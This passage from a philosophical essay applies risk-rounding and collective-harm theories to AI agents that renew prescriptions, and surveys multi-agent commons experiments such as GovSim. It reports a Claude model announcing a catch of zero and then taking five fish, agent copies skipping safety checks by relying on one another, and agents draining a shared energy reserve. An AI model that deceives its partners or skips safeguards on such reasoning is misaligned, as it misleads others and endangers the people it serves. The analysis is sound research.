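| 1 in a million of killing one person | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 in a million of killing a thousand people | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million of killing a million people | 1 | 1 |

Probability discounting would treat these three risks alike, because their probability is the same. Barrington leaves probabilities intact and rounds only the expected wrong, so a tiny chance of an enormous harm still counts. The rule also works better when every option is dangerous. Suppose two acts carry almost the same high risk of killing someone, and the slightly riskier one would also cure billions of headaches. Someone who discounts small probabilities and has an absolute duty not to kill must choose the safer act. Under Barrington's rule, the two risks will nearly always round to the same number, so the agent can choose the act that cures the headaches.

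Even if approving a prescription that kills someone counts as killing, the constraint against killing doesn't forbid an agent from skipping one search, because the risk rounds to zero. But the agent should still run the search, because under the tie-breaker the ten minutes of expected life it saves outweigh the ten seconds of waiting. Rounding allows an agent to take a small risk only for the sake of a larger benefit.

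The rule causes problems when many agents apply it. Together, a million skipped searches carry an expected wrong of one killing, although each one rounds to zero. Barrington recognises the problem for a single agent, who might replace one fatal act with a series of acts that each have a small chance of killing. In a footnote, he suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk. That doesn't help with copies of an agent, since each copy may have taken almost no risk before. The natural extension, which Barrington doesn't discuss, is to count the risks that all the copies have taken.

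This extension could make the agents useless. Suppose all the copies share a daily allowance of 0.0005 expected killings, and that even with the search, one approval in ten million kills somebody. After about 5,000 approvals, the agents would use up the allowance and have to stop. Patients would then go without their medicine, however many died, because an absolute duty not to kill need not include a duty to save lives. The developer could raise the allowance as the number of patients grows. But choosing the right allowance would mean weighing deaths against benefits, which an absolute constraint is supposed to rule out.

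One of Barrington's examples shows the same tension. Ronnie points a revolver with a hundred chambers at Amber. One chamber is loaded, but he doesn't know which. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise it will only frighten her. If a 1% risk can be treated as zero, Ronnie should fire. Yet if he knew whether the loaded chamber was in position, he should not fire in either case. Barrington accepts this result. But a developer whose thousand machines each fired in Ronnie's situation would know that about ten of them would kill someone, which is what the constraint was meant to prevent.

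The rule also affects how developers should train agents. If an agent practises on 100,000 prescriptions and always skips the search, there is only about a 10% chance that any simulated patient dies. An agent that learns only from results would probably learn that skipping saves time and does no harm. Barrington suggests penalising an agent for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good, or adding a second system that vetoes dangerous acts. Both methods need a risk estimate that doesn't come only from the agent's experience.

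### Who answers for the agent's attitude to risk

Barrington says that the rounding unit depends on the context but doesn't say who should set it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report funded by OpenAI, addresses that question. It distinguishes agents that represent their users from agents that are simply tools. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name should probably copy that person's attitude to risk. A tool can have an attitude chosen by its developer, just as an investment company offers a few funds with different levels of risk. One option in between is an agent that copies its user's attitude but can't become more reckless than the developer allows.

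Clatterbuck and colleagues say that people are reckless if they know they are imposing a risk on others and don't take adequate precautions. They are negligent if they don't know about the risk but should have found out. By these definitions, a developer who never studied what happens when agents skip the search would be negligent. A developer who knew that skipping it causes one death a day, and still released the agents to save ten seconds per prescription, would be reckless.

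They conclude that developers have a duty to test their agents extensively before release. But a one-in-a-million risk is hard to find this way. Even if three million test prescriptions produced no deaths, the developer could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. For risks this small, records of what agents do after release may be more informative than tests before it.

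Clatterbuck and colleagues don't expect AI agents to be morally accountable any time soon, because that would require them to understand why their acts are right or wrong. They compare a person who uses an AI agent to an adult who gets a child to rob a bank. The adult directs the robbery and bears most of the responsibility, even if the child holds the gun. Developers can also be in the adult's position, especially if they monitor and update the agent.

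Putting a person nominally in charge isn't enough. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supervising it. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the driver believed was still working, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a user's approval of an agent's plan counts as real endorsement only if the user has enough time and information to judge the plan. A pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of renewals an hour would likewise be the wrong person to blame for a missed search.

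Clatterbuck and colleagues give no figure for an acceptable risk, because they think it depends on the stakes and the setting. So they can't say whether the prescription agent should skip the search. But they explain why the developer must find out how large the risk is and tell the pharmacies before leaving the decision to them.

### What the positions imply about the search

The main positions in the debate about collective harm also have implications for the prescription agent. Their defenders don't discuss this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their views.

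| Position | May the agent skip a ten-second search? |
|---|---|
| Small chances count in full | No, because the expected benefit is much greater than the cost |
| Imperceptible harms count | No, but the delay to each patient also counts, even if nobody notices it |
| An act can be wrong as one of a set | This adds little, because each death results from one skipped search |
| Taking part matters | No, because the agents couldn't all be free to skip it without people dying |
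| Very small probabilities may be ignored | Yes with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, no with Monton's of 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| One contribution's effect may be close to zero | Only if other safeguards make the real chance much lower than one in a million |
| Thresholds apply to the total risk | No, because the total is about one death a day |

The positions agree more than usual because the search takes little effort and nobody could call a death imperceptible. Apart from views that ignore any chance below a high threshold, Martin Smith's is probably the most favourable to skipping the search. He might allow the agent to ignore the risk if a fatal mistake could get past the other safeguards only through some abnormal failure. But one death a day in the pharmacies' records would make it hard to keep treating such failures as abnormal.

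The answers differ if the search makes each patient wait, say, an hour. Someone who counts small chances in full should then skip the search if an hour's wait is more than about a sixth as bad as losing an hour of life. Under Barrington's rule, a single agent should also skip it, because the risk still rounds to zero. A contractualist who looks at each patient's prospects beforehand could agree, since patients might reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk to avoid the wait. A contractualist who compares complaints afterwards would require the search, because no patient's complaint about waiting is as strong as the complaint of a patient who died.

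### How copies differ from the Harmless Torturers

Each of the thousand Harmless Torturers chooses whether to press a button, and none controls the others, so it is hard to say what is wrong with one press. By contrast, a developer's single decision to make every agent skip the search leads to one death a day. An act consequentialist can condemn that decision by comparing its results with those of the alternative, without appealing to shares of the total or to sets of acts. Parfit's reactor designer, whose choice of a part determines thousands of small risks, is a closer comparison to the developer than the torturers are.

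The agents' choices are also correlated. Suppose three copies of the agent check every prescription in turn. One prescription in 10,000 contains a fatal mistake, and the first two copies each catch 90% of the mistakes they see. Only one mistake in a hundred gets past both, so the third copy's check has at most a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a death. If it reasons from this figure, it may skip the check. But if all three copies skip their checks because each relies on the other two, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. With a million prescriptions a day, about a hundred people then die each day, compared with one if only the third copy skips.

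Each agent's estimate would have been right if the other two had gone on searching. People make this mistake too, but copies of one model with the same instructions are more likely to make it together. So the question "What if everyone felt free to do that?" is especially useful for an AI agent with many copies, because they may all actually do it, whereas a person is usually only imagining that everyone would.

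Copies can also share a fault. The one-in-a-million risk might come from a bug that would make every approval fatal on the same day.

| | Mistakes occur independently | One bug affects every prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone dies that day | About 63% | 1 in a million |
| Deaths if anyone dies | Usually one or two | A million |

The bug puts the developer in the same position as Parfit's nuclear engineer. The expected number of deaths is the same as with independent mistakes, so someone who counts small chances in full should treat the two risks as equally serious. Someone who adds up risks and then applies Buffon's threshold would count the independent mistakes and ignore the bug.

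Thoma's argument for risk neutrality doesn't cover the bug, because it depends on outcomes being independent. If her hundred rescues all succeeded or failed together, always going to the second accident would give a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A designer would then have as much reason to be cautious as a user who faces a single emergency. Developers therefore need to know both how often one agent fails and how strongly their agents' failures are correlated.

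Finally, developers can foresee the total harm. A developer can count how many prescriptions its agents renew, whereas a torturer may not know how many others will come to work. The developer can therefore predict about one death a day, even if it can't predict which patient will die. This makes "my agent almost certainly did no harm" a much weaker excuse for the developer than for a single pharmacist. The excuse is stronger if agents from many companies contribute to the same harm, because no single company then controls the total.

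### When refusing a small risk does more harm

Small benefits add up across copies just as small risks do. Suppose a more cautious agent refuses to renew any prescription that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death and instead refers the patient to a pharmacist, which takes a day. If a day without medicine gives each patient a two-in-a-million chance of dying, a million referrals will on average prevent one death and cause two. Deaths from the delay may also be harder to trace to the agent than deaths from a prescription it approved, which gives a developer who fears blame a reason to prefer the more cautious agent even though more patients die.

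The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should act as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver giving colleagues a lift should ask before driving them with broken seat belts, but needn't ask before making them late by repairing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but leaves out the harm of depriving them of gains. They cite an investment company's figures, in which $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one.

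The aggressive portfolio also had a worst loss of 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one, so some investors might still reasonably choose the safer option. But a client could fairly complain about an adviser who chose it without asking. Caution can also lead to more deaths. Thoma's rescue centre saves about fifty fewer people in every hundred emergencies if it always goes where it is certain to save someone. An agent that refuses small risks therefore isn't safe by default, and a developer has to compare the harm its refusals cause with the harm they prevent.

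Clatterbuck and colleagues add that automation may change which attitude to risk makes sense. Many people would refuse a single bet on a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails, but would accept a hundred such bets. The average gain is $125 a bet, not the $250 they give, and someone who takes a hundred bets has about a 7% chance of losing money overall. If an agent lets a person make a decision hundreds of times instead of once, being risk-averse about each one means giving up more. They also warn that automated systems are often correlated, in which case extra decisions reduce the risk much less.

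### Language models that share a resource

Researchers have tested whether groups of AI agents that share a resource can avoid a collective harm. In GovSim, the simulated fishery from *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can take ten tons a month indefinitely. The stock collapses if it falls below five tons. The agents choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. Two similar games involve sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river.

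The researchers tested fifteen language models in 2024. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, and most of the others exhausted it within two months. Among the more successful models, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell to 33%.

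The universalization prompt in *Cooperate or Collapse* told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups with this prompt lasted four months longer on average. This large improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning, because the prompt gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models couldn't work out for themselves. Models that were better at calculating the limit also lasted longer without the prompt. A fairer test would give every group the limit and ask only some of them what would happen if everyone exceeded it.

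*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the five agents in a GovSim run use separate instances of one language model. The game therefore tests what happens when copies share a disposition, but not what happens when each contribution is negligible, since each agent is responsible for about a fifth of the total catch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents sustained a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. This fits the explanation that many early failures came from a lack of foresight.

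More recent models can still fail even when they have information about the future. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of one model in charge of four households that shared an energy reserve. Each household needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours from the reserve every night, so the four together needed 11. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate.

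The researchers then varied how fast the reserve could refill. When it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 nearly always kept it at a healthy level. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they almost completely drained it in 29 of 30 runs, each lasting 24 rounds. They then needed at least 93% of their emergency electricity in the second half of the run, so the agents mostly harmed their own later supply.

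The households could have avoided this failure by cutting their flexible use or storing more energy in the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the reserve would have lasted under a single policy for all four households, or with selfish households that gave enough weight to later rounds. Each request looked reasonable on the night, so the researchers conclude that testing one response at a time would miss the failure. The models ran with little reasoning effort and two of the three were lightweight versions, so the result may not apply to the strongest agents. It does show that the conflict can arise without any agent wanting to harm the others.

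Agents can also reason correctly about a threshold and still follow a dangerous rule. In a game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), three agents share a lake that can safely lose nine fish. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch none and then caught five. It explained in writing that the others had caught none, so a total of five was safe. Kagan's 67th chicken buyer, who knows that the purchase won't trigger an order, reasons the same way. But if all three agents had acted on this reasoning at once, they would have caught fifteen fish.

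In another run, the same model announced a catch of two but took none. The others had apparently caught seven, and its explanation was that this number might not be final. Uncertainty about the total made it hold back near the threshold, as expected-value reasoning recommends. These individual examples don't show how often the model reasons either way.

If agents can't rely on one another's restraint, they might adopt rules that bind them all. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can penalise large catches, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, fishing alone can't support all five agents. The agents readily proposed rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never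 passed them.

The agents could therefore identify a rule that would prevent the collapse but be unwilling to adopt it. This isn't clearly a moral failure, because a group that readily expels its members for the common good could be dangerous in other ways. The choice is also much harder than in the pharmacy case, where the rule that prevents the deaths takes ten seconds of each patient's time and a developer can adopt it without a vote.
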